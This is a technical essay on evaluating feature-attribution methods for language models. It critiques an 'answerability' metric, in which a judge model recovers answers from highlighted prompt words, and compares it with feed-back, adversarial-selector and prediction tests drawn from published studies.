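An accurate highlight for Model B contains "professionally" and "plays". Model B recovers its answer from these words, but the judge doesn't, because only Model B associates them with basketball. An attribution method therefore fails on this prompt if it correctly reports the shortcut and succeeds if it wrongly reports the name.

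When neither reader recovers the answer, the highlight may be bad, as in the last row, or it may be too small. In "Dara had four apples and bought three, so the number of apples she has is", a highlight of "four" and "apples" leaves out "three", which both readers need, even if the highlighted words are the two most important ones.

To show how often the judge and the explained model agree, the tester has to count the prompts where both recover the answer, only the judge does, only the explained model does, and neither does. The two success rates alone don't determine these counts. If the judge recovers 51% of the answers and the explained model recovers 60%, both could succeed on as few as 11% of the prompts or as many as 51%.

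### A selector that ignores the explained model

A program could get an excellent answerability rate without any access to the explained model. It needs only the prompt, the correct answer *y* and the judge. For the LeBron James prompt, it tries all 35 three-word highlights and keeps one from which the judge replies "basketball". Over *N* prompts, with *r_n* words allowed for prompt *n*, its rate is

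$$\text{AR}_{\text{blind}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{|h| = r_n}\left[J(h) = y_n\right]$$

On the filtered prompts, *y_n* is also the explained model's answer. If the judge always gives the same reply to the same words, no attribution method can achieve a higher answerability rate than this selector, because the selector fails only when every possible highlight of that size fails. Yet it uses no information about the model it is supposed to explain, so it would return the same highlights for all six models in Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' study, however much the models differ.

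Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built something close to this for a classifier of film reviews. For each word, they computed how much more often it occurs in reviews with one label than in reviews with the other. Their selector took a review and the classifier's predicted label, but no other information from the classifier, and returned the words most typical of that label.

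They then gave these words to EVAL-X, a separately trained evaluator from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021). EVAL-X predicts the label from a highlight, much as the judge predicts the answer from one. Its accuracy was 61.5% with one word piece, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on the full reviews. Words such as "brilliant" or "dull" would let almost any reader guess the label, whether or not the classifier had used them.

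Filtering out wrong answers hides this problem. Qwen2-0.5B completed 547 of the 1,208 prompts in KNOWN incorrectly, and on those prompts a selector that picks words pointing to the correct answer would mostly lead the judge away from the model's answer. Restoring those prompts would expose that selector, but not one that also receives the model's answer, as Hsia and colleagues' selector did. If the model had answered "football", such a selector could return "professionally", "plays" and "sport", and the judge might well reply "football".

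### Swapping highlights between models

A better check uses prompts on which two explained models give different answers. Suppose Model 1 answers *a* and Model 2 answers *b*, and an attribution method produces the highlight *h₁* for Model 1 and *h₂* for Model 2. The judge reads both highlights, and the tester checks each reply against both answers:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big([J(h_1) = a] + [J(h_2) = b]\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big([J(h_2) = a] + [J(h_1) = b]\Big)$$

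The tester averages *D* over the prompts. The average is positive if the judge reaches the answer of the model the highlights came from more often than the other model's answer. A selector that ignores the explained model returns *h₁* = *h₂*, so the two halves of *D* cancel, making it zero on every prompt.

For example, Model 1 might complete the LeBron James prompt with "basketball" because of the name. Model 2, which doesn't recognise the name, might complete it with "football" based on "professionally", "plays" and "sport". If the judge outputs "basketball" from Model 1's highlighted words and "football" from Model 2's, *D* is 1. If a method highlights the name for both models, the judge outputs "basketball" both times and *D* is 0.

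KNOWN has enough prompts for the swap. Llama-3-8B completed 875 correctly and Qwen2-0.5B completed 661, so Llama-3-8B got at least 214 right that Qwen2-0.5B got wrong. The filter in the published comparison makes the swap impossible because it keeps those prompts for Llama-3-8B but drops them for Qwen2-0.5B.

A *D* near zero is hard to interpret, because the judge tends to give the true answer even when it sees an honest highlight from a model that was wrong. A clearly positive *D* is more informative, but a selector that receives each model's answer can still produce one by choosing words that hint at *a* for one model and at *b* for the other.

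Detecting that selector requires two models that give the same answer for different reasons, like Models A and B above. The selector receives the same prompt and the same answer, "basketball", for both, so it returns the same highlight, which must misrepresent at least one of the models. The judge's replies can't show which one, but giving the highlighted words back to each model can, because Model B will fail when given "LeBron", "James" and "sport".

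### When the selection itself is the message

Encoding is an extreme case in which the selected words need not be evidence for anything. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that returns a full stop for a positive prediction and a comma for a negative one. A reader who knows the code recovers the prediction every time, although the punctuation is unrelated to the text's sentiment.

Jethani and colleagues show that a selector can learn such a code without anyone intending it. They tested L2X, an existing explanation method that trains a selector together with a predictor, which sees only the selected part of the image. When they trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select one pixel per image, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits.

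One pixel of a handwritten "7" gives very little information about which digit was written. But the selector sees the whole image, so it can identify the digit as a 7 and then pick a pixel from a region it uses only for sevens. The predictor learns during training which digit each region stands for. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selector picks at most one feature under fairly broad conditions: the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the training penalty grows with the number of selected features.

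The difference between evidence and encoding can be written with two probabilities. Let *S* be the positions of the selected words or pixels, *x_S* their contents, and *E*(*x*) the selection that the method makes for input *x*. A highlight encodes the answer when

$$P(y \mid x_S,\ E(x) = S) \quad \text{differs from} \quad P(y \mid x_S)$$

On both sides, the reader knows what these positions contain. On the left, the reader also knows that the selector chose them. For the single pixel, this extra knowledge may raise the probability of "7" from not much above one in ten on the right to close to 1 on the left.

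EVAL-X estimates the probability on the right. Jethani and colleagues train it on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden:

$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\log q_\eta\big(y \mid m(x, r)\big)\Big]$$

Here *r* is the random choice of features to keep, *m*(*x*, *r*) is the input with the others masked, and *q_η* is the evaluator. Because the choice is random, it contains no information about *y*, so the evaluator has no code to learn. They also object to another remedy, ROAR, because it retrains the predictor on inputs masked according to the explanations, and the predictor can then learn the code too.

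An answerability judge is in a similar position to EVAL-X. It is not trained together with the attribution method, and its instructions describe the words only as extracted from an unseen prompt, so it cannot learn a private code. This is an advantage because even a short prompt has many possible highlights that a code could use. The LeBron James prompt has 35 possible three-word highlights, so a selector and a reader who had agreed on a code could distinguish 35 different sports.

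However, the judge has learned English and many facts, and a selector can exploit both. Under Hsia and colleagues' definition, a highlight encodes the prediction if the selector used nothing from the model except the predicted label. By that definition, their list of typical words is also a code, though every reader already understands it. EVAL-X is meant to flag encoding by a sharp fall in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues took to be 10%. The list avoided detection with only ten word pieces.

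Hsia and colleagues also searched for single word pieces that made EVAL-X output the desired label, which requires access to the evaluator. The answerability equivalent is to query the judge until some highlight works, as the selector in the previous section does. Keeping the judge secret would help only partly. Without direct access to EVAL-X, they trained four approximate copies of it and chose the words by the copies' majority vote. With 100 word pieces, the real evaluator's accuracy was 91%.

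Jethani and colleagues describe a related failure that matters for KNOWN, involving features that only determine which other features are relevant. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, shows whether a patient with chest pain needs cardiac imaging or perhaps only a chest X-ray. A selector can leave out the troponin result and highlight the relevant image. The predictor then infers the troponin result from the kind of image it receives.

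In the LeBron James prompt, "sport" similarly determines which fact about him the model has to supply. If the prompt ended in "was born in the city of", the answer would be "Akron". But given only "LeBron" and "James", a judge will probably reply "basketball", his best-known attribute, so a method that misses "sport" would still pass the test on the original prompt. Pairing prompts that name the same person but ask for different facts would reveal the omission, because the judge can't answer both correctly from the name alone.

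### Adding a selector that tries to mislead

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al., 2022) approaches encoding through interactive proofs, in which a verifier exchanges messages with provers that may be untrustworthy. The paper's classifier, Arthur, sees only features that another program has selected from the input. One program, Merlin, selects features to help Arthur find the correct class, while another, Morgana, selects features to lead Arthur to a wrong one. Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features.

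Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could use the punctuation code and reach perfect completeness. Morgana makes the code useless because most positive reviews also contain a comma, which she can select to make Arthur answer "negative". Arthur can resist her only by relying on features that are common in one class and rare in the others, and such features are informative about the class.

A tester could add a Morgana to the answerability test, a selector that searches each prompt for the highlight most likely to produce a wrong answer. For the LeBron James prompt, "plays", "the" and "sport" might lead the judge to answer "football". The judge would need to be allowed to reply that the words are not enough, because a judge that must always answer will be easy to mislead. The test would then report how often the judge recovers the answer from a method's highlights and how often Morgana misleads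 it into a wrong answer. A judge that replies "basketball" to any mention of "plays" would do well at recovering answers but would often be misled.

This would make the judge's successes better evidence that the words are informative, but it still wouldn't show that the explained model used them. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, Arthur makes the prediction, so the features he receives are the ones he uses. In the answerability test, the explained model has already made its prediction from the full prompt, and the judge only tries to reproduce it.

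### Giving the highlight back to the explained model

The main alternative is to leave out the judge. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, which introduces an attribution method of the same name (LTP), does this using facts from KNOWN. Like Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, it keeps only the prompts that the model completes correctly. Its recovery test zeroes all but the top-scored tokens and measures how probable the correct answer remains. Its disruption test zeroes the top-scored tokens instead. Both tests are repeated for a range of highlight sizes, and the paper reports the area under each curve. The scores appear to be percentages of the original probability, since some of the paper's other recovery scores exceed 100.

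Good highlights have high recovery and low disruption. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, the last column gives the answerability rates that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B.

| Attribution method | Recovery | Disruption | Recovery minus disruption | Answerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 33.9 | 5.8 | 28.1 | not tested |
| Last-layer attention | 24.8 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 39% |
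| Integrated gradients | 24.5 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 27% |
| Input-times-gradient | 21.3 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 30% |
| Attention rollout | 15.7 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Random words | 22.8 | 14.2 | 8.6 | not tested |

Words chosen by attention rollout preserve the model's answer less well than random words do. Input-times-gradient also does slightly worse than random words on recovery, although its answerability rate is slightly higher than integrated gradients'. The two studies used different versions of the model and different highlight sizes, so small differences in ranking mean little. But an answerability rate of 30% can't show by itself that a method finds words the explained model needs.

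LTP is the paper's own method, and it doesn't lead on every model. On Qwen3-4B, another method, DePass, had higher recovery (26.7 against 22.4) and slightly lower disruption (6.2 against 6.5), although the paper says that results on other models reproduce the same ordering.

DePass splits the model's internal states into one part per input token and follows each part to the output. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, evaluated it on the same collection of facts with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using another version of the feed-back test. They joined the remaining tokens into a new, shorter prompt and measured the relative change in the answer's probability:

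$$\Delta p = \left|\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x})}{p(\hat{y} \mid x)}\right|$$

where *x̃* is the shortened prompt and *ŷ* the correct answer. Removing the top tokens distinguished the methods well, with the largest changes for DePass. Keeping only the top tokens hardly distinguished them. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of the test, since most methods find the tokens that are key to the prediction.

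The absolute value in the formula may add to the problem. If removing distracting words raises the probability of "basketball" from 0.50 to 0.75, Δ*p* is 0.5, the same as if the probability had fallen to 0.25. A low Δ*p* is supposed to be good when only the top tokens remain, so the formula penalises a highlight that makes the model more confident in its answer. A signed difference would avoid this.

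### Broken sentences

Feeding only the highlighted words back to the explained model gives it an unnatural input, a problem that Noiser was designed to reduce and that the judge partly avoids. If the model receives "LeBron James sport", it may fail to produce "basketball" because the text looks like the start of a headline, not because it needed the missing words. Replacing the missing words with zero embeddings isn't obviously better, since a zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word.

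Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that past evaluations typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values, and argue that altered inputs should resemble what the model saw in training. Hsia and colleagues describe the paper's solution as adding randomly masked copies of the examples to the training data, so that the model becomes familiar with masked inputs. This is practical for a small classifier, but someone explaining an existing language model can't retrain it, and a retrained model might work differently anyway.

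The *Layer-wise Target Propagation* results hint at how much the form of the input matters. On KNOWN, the test can remove any word, including the ones just before the answer, and the best recovery score was 33.9. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it removed words only from the supporting paragraph and left the rest of the prompt intact. The best score there was 92.5, and even random words reached 52.4. The tasks differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of the input alone, but the paper uses the milder procedure on SQuAD to reduce artifacts from incomplete sentences.

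The paper also compares LTP's rankings with those from activation patching, which overwrites part of a model's internal computation and measures the effect on the output. On 200 sentences, the two methods shared 70% of their top 20 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. This agreement supports LTP's scores for attention heads, but it doesn't show that replacing the words of a factual prompt with zeros is harmless.

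Hsia and colleagues show that scores can mislead badly when a model's behaviour on fragments is unrelated to its behaviour on whole texts. They wrapped a classifier in a program that first detects the type of input. The program passes full texts to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. If the program detects a highlight, it reports 100% confidence in the corresponding label, and if it detects a text with the highlight removed, it reports 0%.

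On film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens by attention highlighted, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it rose from 0.03 to 0.73 with highlights from integrated gradients. Sufficiency, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, rose by an average of 0.05 on the reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words of a review.

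The sum of comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency can't exceed 1, because if the classifier's confidence on the full text is *c*, the first can be at most *c* and the second at most 1 − *c*. On the reviews, randomly chosen words reached a sum of 0.77 with the wrapper, while the best real method reached 0.37 without it.

The wrapper shows that faithfulness scores measure how a model responds to damaged inputs, which can change completely while everything a user would see stays the same. It isn't evidence that published scores are fraudulent, because no ordinary language model contains such a wrapper. The wrapper wouldn't affect an answerability test, which uses only the model's answer to the full prompt and the highlight for that answer. Cheating on that test would require manipulating the highlights, as the selector that ignores the model does.

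The judge also handles fragments better, because it is told to expect them and was trained to follow instructions. When it fails, missing information is a more likely reason than broken grammar. But the judge is a different model from the one being explained, and it handles fragments partly by supplying facts of its own. If the judge can recover "basketball" from "LeBron James sport" and the explained model can't, the tester still doesn't know whether the explained model needed the other words or failed only because of the format.

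A tester can reduce the problem on the explained model's side by replacing words instead of deleting them. The tester keeps the highlighted words "LeBron", "James" and "sport" and rewrites the rest so that the model still sees a normal sentence, such as "The sport that made LeBron James famous is". The rewrites must not add clues such as "NBA" or "dunk". If the model gives the same answer after several such rewrites, the highlighted words are probably sufficient. Model B would stop giving the answer once "professionally plays" was replaced, and broken grammar could not explain the change.

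### Answerability as a measure of plausibility

Most of these objections no longer apply if the answerability rate is only meant to measure plausibility, as Ghasemi Madani and colleagues intended. A reader who can't infer the answer from the highlighted words probably won't accept them as a reason for it. Hase and colleagues' crowd ratings of written explanations support this. The selector that ignores the model is then no longer a counterexample, because its highlights are plausible even though they don't explain the model.

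An easy-to-run measure of this is worth having, because a faithful highlight that nobody can interpret is of little use in a product. The test also works when the explained model is available only through an API and the attribution scores come from elsewhere, whereas zeroing embeddings requires direct access to the model.

A problem arises when developers use the rate to choose an attribution method and then present its highlights as accounts of what the model did. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues make this easy by taking a higher answerability score to mean that a method is better at "isolating the minimal semantic requirements for prediction". Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if efforts to raise its score also bring the improvement people want. Raising the answerability rate would give the judge better hints, but with a model like Model B, it would favour highlights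 that hide the shortcut.

The judge is more useful in combination with the feed-back test. Prompts on which the explained model recovers its answer but the judge doesn't are worth reading by hand, because they may contain cues that only the explained model can use. For Model B, many of these prompts would have highlights with "professionally" and "plays", and a developer could replace the names in them to check whether the names affect the model's answer.

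## Applying the test to questions, longer answers and new inputs

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues restricted the answerability test to datasets such as KNOWN, where the answer is a single meaningful word that has to be inferred from the prompt. They also had their six models continue Wikipedia biographies for ten tokens. For these continuations they measured only faithfulness, scoring each new token separately and averaging the results.

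Answerability can't be averaged over tokens in this way. Many of the ten tokens are words like "was" and "the", and even if the judge replied "the", this would reveal almost nothing about the highlight. A judge given half of a biography's opening words also can't identify which point in the continuation to fill in. Questions and longer answers therefore need a different procedure.

### Questions about a passage

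A reading-comprehension prompt consists of a passage and a question about it. In an example from Hong and Roth, the passage mentions that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The question is who patented such an engine in 1805. If the tester selects the highlight from the whole prompt, the judge might receive only "Arthur", "Woolf", "engine" and "1805". Those words don't indicate whether the answer should be the person, the machine or the year.

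The simplest solution is to show the question in full every time and select words only from the passage. MExGen, the attribution framework introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, lets users exclude the question from scoring, along with fixed parts of the prompt such as the label "Context:". However, the test then no longer covers how the model interprets the question. If the explained model overlooked the word "not" in the question, no highlight from the passage would show it. To check for such errors, a tester can run a second version that shows the full passage and selects words from the question.

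Showing the judge the question also makes the control without a highlight much harder to beat, because the judge may answer from memory. Random highlights, like the real ones, should come only from the passage.

The retained share has to be smaller too. If the answer is one word that occurs once in a 120-word passage, a random half of the passage (60 words) contains it 50% of the time, and the judge only has to find it. Ten random words contain it about 8% of the time.

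Some datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, which Hong and Roth used, contain questions that the passage doesn't answer. If the explained model correctly replies that there is no answer, a judge given only the highlighted words "the" and "of" may well reply the same. The test would then give a useless highlight a good score, so the tester should report these questions separately.

### Different wordings, and another metric called answerability

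Exact matching becomes less reliable as answers get longer, because there are more ways to phrase them. Researchers in information retrieval have worked on this problem for a different metric that they also call answerability. In *EXAM++*, Farzi and Dietz (2024) evaluate the passages that a search system retrieves or generates for a query by writing exam questions about the query and checking how many the passages answer. This metric involves no explained model or attribution scores, so a high score means only that the passages are informative.

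Some of their methods for comparing answers are still useful here. One converts both answers to lower case, removes common words, reduces the rest to their stems and accepts a match if the edit distance is less than 20% of the longer answer's length. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The rule allows for small spelling differences, but it would also accept "March 1985" for "March 1984", which differ in one character out of ten, and reject "increase" for "rise".

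Farzi and Dietz therefore also asked a language model whether the two answers were equally correct. For an exam question about what the water table does in very wet times, the answer was "rise", and this check accepted "increase", "be higher" and a full sentence that restated the question.

Their easiest method skips the comparison. A model rates from 0 to 5 how well a passage answers the question, without first extracting an answer. This would not work for testing highlights, because a judge could give a highlight a 5 for supporting a clear answer even if the model being explained gave a different one.

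### Choosing the output from several candidates

A judge will almost never reproduce a whole summary word for word. One alternative is to show it several summaries and ask which one the explained model wrote. In the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) tried this with one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles.

The model to be explained was DistilBART, a small summarizer with about 306 million parameters. The judge was Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained to evaluate text. For each article, it chose among five summaries:

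- DistilBART's summary
- a summary by Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- a summary by Flan-T5-XL
- the human-written summary of the article
- a human-written summary of an unrelated article

Before choosing, the judge saw three other articles with DistilBART's summaries. In the second condition, these examples also included the sentences or phrases that MExGen scored as most important.

On 100 articles, the judge picked DistilBART's summary 6.4% of the time without attributions, compared with 20% for random guessing. It picked Llama's summary 82.8% of the time and never picked the unrelated one. With attributions, its accuracy was 6.0% to 8.6%, depending on how many sentences or phrases it saw, and these differences were within the variation between runs. On another 200 articles, its accuracy was 6.2% without attributions, about the same with sentences, and 4.2% to 4.5% with phrases.

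Urban concludes that the judge chose the most fluent candidate, although it was instructed not to prefer a response for being more fluent, detailed or human-like. In one case, the judge described DistilBART's style as concise and free of embellishment, then chose Llama's summary, the longest of the five. Llama's summaries were generally longer and more detailed as well as more fluent, so the experiment can't separate a preference for fluency from a preference for length or detail.

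The judge might also have favoured Llama's summaries because it is a Llama model itself. When Urban removed them, the judge picked DistilBART's summary 32.2% of the time and the human-written one 41.6% of the time, where chance was now 25%. So the judge still did poorly without a Llama candidate. This doesn't rule out an earlier bias towards Llama's summaries, because the judge could no longer choose them.

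Comparing two summaries at a time is more informative. The judge chose DistilBART's summary over Llama's in 17 of 200 comparisons, over the human-written summary in 99 of 200, and over Flan-T5's in 108 of 200. The last two results are close to chance, so the judge hardly recognized DistilBART's style even when the alternative was not from Llama. A preference for fluent text is therefore only part of the problem.

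Urban also tried labelling Llama's summaries in the examples as not written by the target model. This raised accuracy to 11.4%, the best result with all five candidates. Adding attributions lowered it to 9.2% with sentences and 8.0% with phrases.

Urban gives two reasons why the attributions didn't help. All competent summarizers use the same opening sentences, because news articles put the main facts first, so highlighting them doesn't distinguish the models. Highlighted phrases can also suggest the wrong model. In an article about a police raid, MExGen highlighted a phrase giving the ages of three boys. Llama copied the ages into its summary, while DistilBART wrote "three teenage boys".

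This is weak evidence about answerability, because the judge received the whole test article and attributions only for other articles. It had to learn from three examples how DistilBART tends to summarize, then recognize those tendencies in a new summary. A small judge, compressed to fit in limited memory, may be especially bad at this. DistilBART's summaries also often contain made-up facts, which judges learn to mark down during training.

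A candidate test closer to answerability would show the judge only the highlight from the test article. It would also need better alternatives, because the summary of an unrelated article was too easy to reject and the other models' summaries differed from DistilBART's mainly in style. A tester could have the explained model summarize several versions of the article, each with one important fact changed, and use those summaries as the alternatives. The candidates would then have roughly the same style, so the judge would need the right facts from the highlight to choose between them.

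### Scoring the key points of a long output

Another option is to break the output into facts and check which of them the judge can recover. Farzi and Dietz provide a model for this in their coverage score. For a query *q* with exam questions *R_q* and a set of passages *P*, it is

$$\text{EXAM-Cover}_\tau(P) = \frac{1}{|R_q|}\left|\bigcup_{p \in P}\{r \in R_q : \text{grade}(p, r) \ge \tau\}\right|$$

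The score is the share of questions that at least one passage answers with a grade of τ or better. A limit on the number of passages, for example 20, prevents a system from raising its score by returning a very long response.

For a highlight *h*, the tester can write questions *q_1* to *q_m* about the explained model's output, with the answers *a_1* to *a_m* that the output gives. The score is then

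$$\text{Coverage}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[J(h, q_i) \approx a_i\right]$$

where *J* is the judge and ≈ means that the two answers match in meaning. The retained share has the same role as the limit on passages.

DistilBART's summary of the police article was "Three teenage boys have been charged in connection with a drugs raid in Newport." This suggests asking who was charged, in connection with what, and where. MExGen scored two phrases highest, one giving the boys' ages and one about possessing a Class A drug with intent to supply. From these, a judge could probably work out that three teenage boys were charged. It might guess that there had been a raid, but it couldn't determine that the raid was in Newport. The article doesn't mention Newport, only a raid by Gwent Police in "the city", so DistilBART must have supplied the name. A highlight that explained this part of the summary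 would probably need to include "Gwent".

The coverage would therefore be one third or two thirds, and the tester could see which fact was missing. But the questions can give information away. For example, "In which city was the drugs raid?" reveals that there was a raid. So the tester should also ask the judge the same questions with no highlight and with random phrases in place of the highlight, and present each question separately.

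The usual way of attributing a long output may also hide the importance of "Gwent". Where a model's probabilities are available, MExGen reduces the output to one number, the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$S(x; y) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *y* is the original output, *ℓ* its length in tokens and *x* the input, possibly with parts removed. Suppose removing "Gwent" lowers the log-probability of "Newport" by 2.8 and leaves the other 13 words unchanged. If each word is one token, the average falls by only 0.2. A phrase that slightly lowers the log-probability of every word could score higher. To explain a single fact, the tester can average over only the tokens that express it and compute a separate highlight for each question.

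If the model returns only text, MExGen can compare the original output with the output for the altered input, using measures such as BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their tokens' embeddings. The same kind of measure could compare the explained model's summary with one that the judge writes from the highlight. But two summaries of the same raid would probably get a high similarity score even if they named different cities, so separate questions are better at detecting missing facts.

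### Predicting the answer to another question

Someone who reads an explanation often wants to know how the model will behave on other inputs, but answerability doesn't measure whether the explanation helps with that. Model B from the previous section, for example, answers "basketball" whenever a prompt contains "professionally plays". Suppose the judge learns that Model B gave this answer for LeBron James and has to predict its answer for Serena Williams. If the highlight is "LeBron", "James" and "sport", the judge will probably predict "tennis", which is wrong. If it is "professionally" and "plays", the judge has at least some reason to predict "basketball". The accurate highlight can therefore score better on a prediction test, even though it failed the answerability test.

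In Hong and Roth's experiment, the judge was GPT-5-mini, which made predictions of this kind for 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. The judge's input included the model's answer to the first question, even when it included no explanation.

For the highlights, Hong and Roth used MExGen to find the highest-scored sentence in the passage and then the highest-scored word within it. A fixed template turned these into a statement about what the model had relied on. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the highlights as fluent sentences, and they collected from the explained models both a justification written after the answer and step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the judge's exact-match accuracy. The last column shows the results for Llama with DeepSeek-R1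 as the judge instead.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Highlights rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

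Naming a single word had no detectable effect. For Llama, the top word corrected 58 of the judge's predictions and made 62 correct ones wrong. None of the three changes with GPT-5-mini is statistically significant under McNemar's test. Naming three words instead of one didn't help much, with a gain of at most 1.8 points. Naming three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

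The engine example suggests one reason. The top word was "Arthur", but the judge already had the model's answer, "Arthur Woolf", so the highlight added nothing. In another published example, the answer was "pseudo-sciences" and the top word was "pseudo". Both words would score well in an answerability test because they reveal part of the answer. A method could therefore have a high answerability rate without helping to predict what the model will do next.

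These results don't show that all word-level highlights are useless for prediction. Hong and Roth named one to three words from a whole passage, while Ghasemi Madani and colleagues kept half of a short prompt. The follow-up questions were also about different facts, so even a perfect explanation of why the model answered "Arthur Woolf" might not help with the next question.

Unlike the judge, people may not need whole sentences. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners found no significant preference between sentence-only highlights and highlights that also included phrases. But the survey only asked which highlights people liked and didn't test what they could predict from them.

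### Why whole sentences helped

Hong and Roth checked whether just any sentence would have helped by giving the judge randomly chosen ones for Llama. These added 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top-scored sentence, so MExGen's choice of sentence mattered a good deal, at least with GPT-5-mini.

The gain may still have little to do with how the explained model works. Hong and Roth say the judge receives the full original input, but the prompts in their appendix have no place for the passage. If those prompts are complete, the judge never saw the passage, and a highlighted sentence gave it text that might contain the answer to the second question. One of their examples supports this interpretation. Asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and given no explanation, the judge predicted 1890. The explained model's reasoning mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine,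 founded in 1263. Guessing 1890 would be odd if the judge had seen a passage about that office.

It would also help explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit. The rewritten engine example keeps Woolf's 1805 patent but drops the method he invented in 1804, which another question might be about. But missing text can't explain why adding the top word to the top sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, since the judge still had the whole sentence. It seems that the form of an explanation can affect the judge even when the evidence is the same.

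The results with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge are another reason for caution. The gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, and there was no random-sentence control for this judge, so it isn't clear that MExGen's choice of sentence helped. Step-by-step reasoning held up much better, with a gain of 17.9 points. When the explanation was the top sentence, the two judges made exactly the same prediction for only 28.6% of the examples. They agreed only 40.3% of the time on whether the model would give any answer, which is below the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Hong and Roth report that DeepSeek-R1 predicted "no answer" much more often, at least for the rewritten highlights.

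Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains, but most of the information in it was not specific to the model that wrote it. When Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answer, the average gain was 19.6 points, about nine tenths of the 21.5-point gain when both came from the same model. This makes sense because models that read the same passage correctly will often give the same answer. Hong and Roth didn't repeat this test with highlighted sentences, so nobody knows how much of the gain from highlighting is specific to the model.

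They also replaced the judge with a trained student. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate an explained model's answers, and trained a second copy on the explanations as well. At test time, both students read the passage and the new question without an explanation. Training on top-sentence explanations changed exact-match accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral.

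For each type of explanation, Hong and Roth computed the rank correlation between the judge's gains and the student's. It was clearly positive for step-by-step reasoning but weak or negative for the highlights. Each correlation uses only six pairs of numbers, from three models and two accuracy measures, so the exact values mean little. The lack of any benefit from sentences is more informative. The students could already read the passage, so a sentence copied from it gave them no new text.

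A better test of highlights on new inputs would give the judge the full passage in both conditions and mark the highlighted words in only one, so that only the marks could change its prediction. Marking random words, or the words highlighted for another model, would show whether any gain in the judge's accuracy depends on the model being explained.

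## Checking the metric on inputs where the important words are known

Nobody knows which words in the KNOWN prompts each model used, so results on KNOWN can't show whether better attribution methods get higher answerability rates. A tester can check this by writing prompts whose important words are known in advance, then ranking several attribution methods twice, once by how many of those words they highlight and once by their answerability rates. If the two rankings agree, it is more reasonable to rely on answerability for ordinary prompts.

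Testing the metric on constructed prompts requires no human rationales, but the prompt's writer knows only where the answer appears in the text. The model may have answered from memory or by a shortcut. A good construction also controls what the model uses to answer, and existing constructions differ a lot in how well they do this.

### Evidence beside irrelevant text

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used prompts from LongRA in which the important words are known. In one, a traveller lands in Japan and falls asleep, a distracting sentence in brackets describes a dream about a grandmother, and the text ends with "I was staying in the capital". The model should continue with "Tokyo". For prompts about countries and capitals, they added up each method's scores on the two key words ("Japan" and "capital" here). They also compared the total for the distracting sentence with the total for the rest.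 They report that Noiser gave the key words the most weight and the distracting sentence little. They show the results only in charts without exact figures, and only for this category.

LongRA specifies where the evidence is, which nearly establishes what the model used. The model is very unlikely to answer "Tokyo" here without using "Japan", although only replacing the word would prove it. Assuming that the distractor had no effect is less safe, because an irrelevant sentence can make the model less sure of its answer. A faithful method should then give that sentence some weight.

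For an answerability test on LongRA, the usual retained share of 50% would be too large. The example has 35 words, 15 of them in the distractor, so a 17-word highlight could contain the whole distractor plus "Japan" and "capital". The judge would probably answer "Tokyo", and the method would pass with 15 of its 17 words in the wrong sentence. A smaller highlight makes the test much stricter, because five random words include both key words less than 2% of the time, compared with 23% for 17 random words.

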